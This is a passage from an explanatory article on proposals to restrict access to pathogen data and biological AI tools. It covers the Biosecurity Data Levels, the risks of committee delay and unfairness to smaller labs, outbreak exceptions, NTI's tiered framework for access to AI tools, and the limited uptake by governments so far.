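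The evidence is mildly encouraging for restricting pathogen data. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families from the training data, the performance of their 650-million-parameter model fell mainly on those families, so it had not simply learned about them from the others. It is unclear whether a model a hundred times larger would have the same limitation. Wei and colleagues' results are less reassuring, because restored knowledge could generalise more broadly when models predicted sequences.

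### Delay, fairness and outbreaks

Scientists have good reason to expect a screening committee to be slow. NIH committees can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data. Researchers have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary, and appealing them is difficult or impossible. The National Academies add that the committee for one large NIH database consisted entirely of federal employees, which many researchers disliked.

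All of Us avoids some of the delay by approving people instead of individual requests. A researcher's institution signs a contract, and the researcher takes a course, passes an exam and accepts a code of conduct. After that, the researcher only needs to create a new workspace and publicly describe the work to start a new study. This approach would be too loose for BDL-4, where the purpose matters as much as the person, but it might suit the lower levels.

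Bloomfield and colleagues propose that an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, write the rules. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting it, and a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. A scientist who disagreed could appeal to an independent body. The rules would cover private companies as well as researchers with government grants, since many earlier American rules applied only to researchers with such grants.

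The proposal doesn't specify the deadline in days or what happens if a committee misses it. If the request is then approved automatically, anyone could exploit an overloaded committee. If it is refused automatically, the deadline gives the scientist very little protection.

The cost of compliance could also exclude smaller laboratories. The Science paper, as quoted by Newsmax, calls on governments to ensure that the rules do not exclude "researchers from less wealthy institutions or nations". Bloomfield and colleagues propose that Congress fund a shared research environment, with user fees covering part of its running costs. That would help a small American university, but a laboratory in Ghana might still struggle to pay the fees or prove its credentials to an American board.

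Outbreaks are the hardest case, because researchers need data quickly and the most useful data may be the most restricted. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, considers a hypothetical in which the scheme was in force in January 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January, and within weeks laboratories around the world were studying how the virus entered cells. Companies were using the results to design vaccines before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Under the scheme, some of this data might have been classified as BDL-3 or BDL-4.

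Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions during a significant outbreak. The blog post objects that a panel would have had to make that decision before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was, and it calls for an exception that doesn't depend on lengthy deliberation. One solution would be to release specified kinds of data automatically when a health agency reports a new virus spreading between people. But nobody could recall the data after a false alarm.

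### NTI's tiers for biological AI tools

In January 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, published a related scheme, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026). The scheme restricts access to finished tools instead of the data behind them. Carter and Butchello based it on case studies, interviews with developers and other experts, and a workshop.

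Their framework has four risk levels. According to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), another blog post from the University of Virginia, the lowest level includes a tool that predicts how proteins interact, and the highest includes a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with functional data. Only tools at the lowest level would be fully open. For the others, users would have to show that they are legitimate, and at the highest level they might need project documentation and institutional oversight.

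The checks also depend on how a user accesses the tool. Someone who downloads the weights can remove any safeguards and pass the model on. Carter and Butchello allow lighter checks for access through an API, because the model stays on the developer's machines, users can do neither of these things, and the developer can monitor their requests. Google DeepMind already does something similar with AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. Anyone can use a version of it through an API, but only users with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights.

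NTI's framework is voluntary, so it can't stop a careless developer from training a dangerous model on public data. The data levels could make that harder, but they do nothing about dangerous models already in circulation. Carter and Butchello point out that a competent user with enough computing power can rebuild a model from its code and training data, so restricting the data can also restrict access to the model.

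Using both would provide some defence in depth, unless both accept the same university login as proof of legitimacy.

According to the blog post that compares the schemes, academic developers are unlikely to follow NTI's. Universities reward researchers for releasing code and weights openly, and most promotion committees would give little credit for a restricted release. Hosting a model for approved users also costs money for as long as anyone needs it. Carter and Butchello want funders to provide free or cheap computing to developers who restrict access. This would address the hosting cost but not the career incentives.

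### Government adoption

No government appears to have adopted the Biosecurity Data Levels. In the United States, Congress would have to create the Pathogen Data Board, though Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the NIH could write initial rules if Congress is slow. *Deterrence by Resilience*, an August 2026 Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, makes recommendations on biological data governance.

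A new American policy on high-risk biological research requires researchers, institutions and agencies to assess the most dangerous work before the government funds it, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Judging by that summary, the policy covers experiments but not who can later train a model on the results. It also works through public funding, the approach that Bloomfield and colleagues criticise for missing private research.

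In Britain, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced a new organisation on 24 October, with up to £300 million from the government and AI companies. The lab's first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments, so it is unlikely to decide soon who may access pathogen data.

Some databases already restrict access voluntarily. Carter and Butchello cite GISAID, an international database of influenza and other virus genomes, which requires users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms. These requirements are close to BDL-1 and much weaker than what Bloomfield and colleagues want for functional data.
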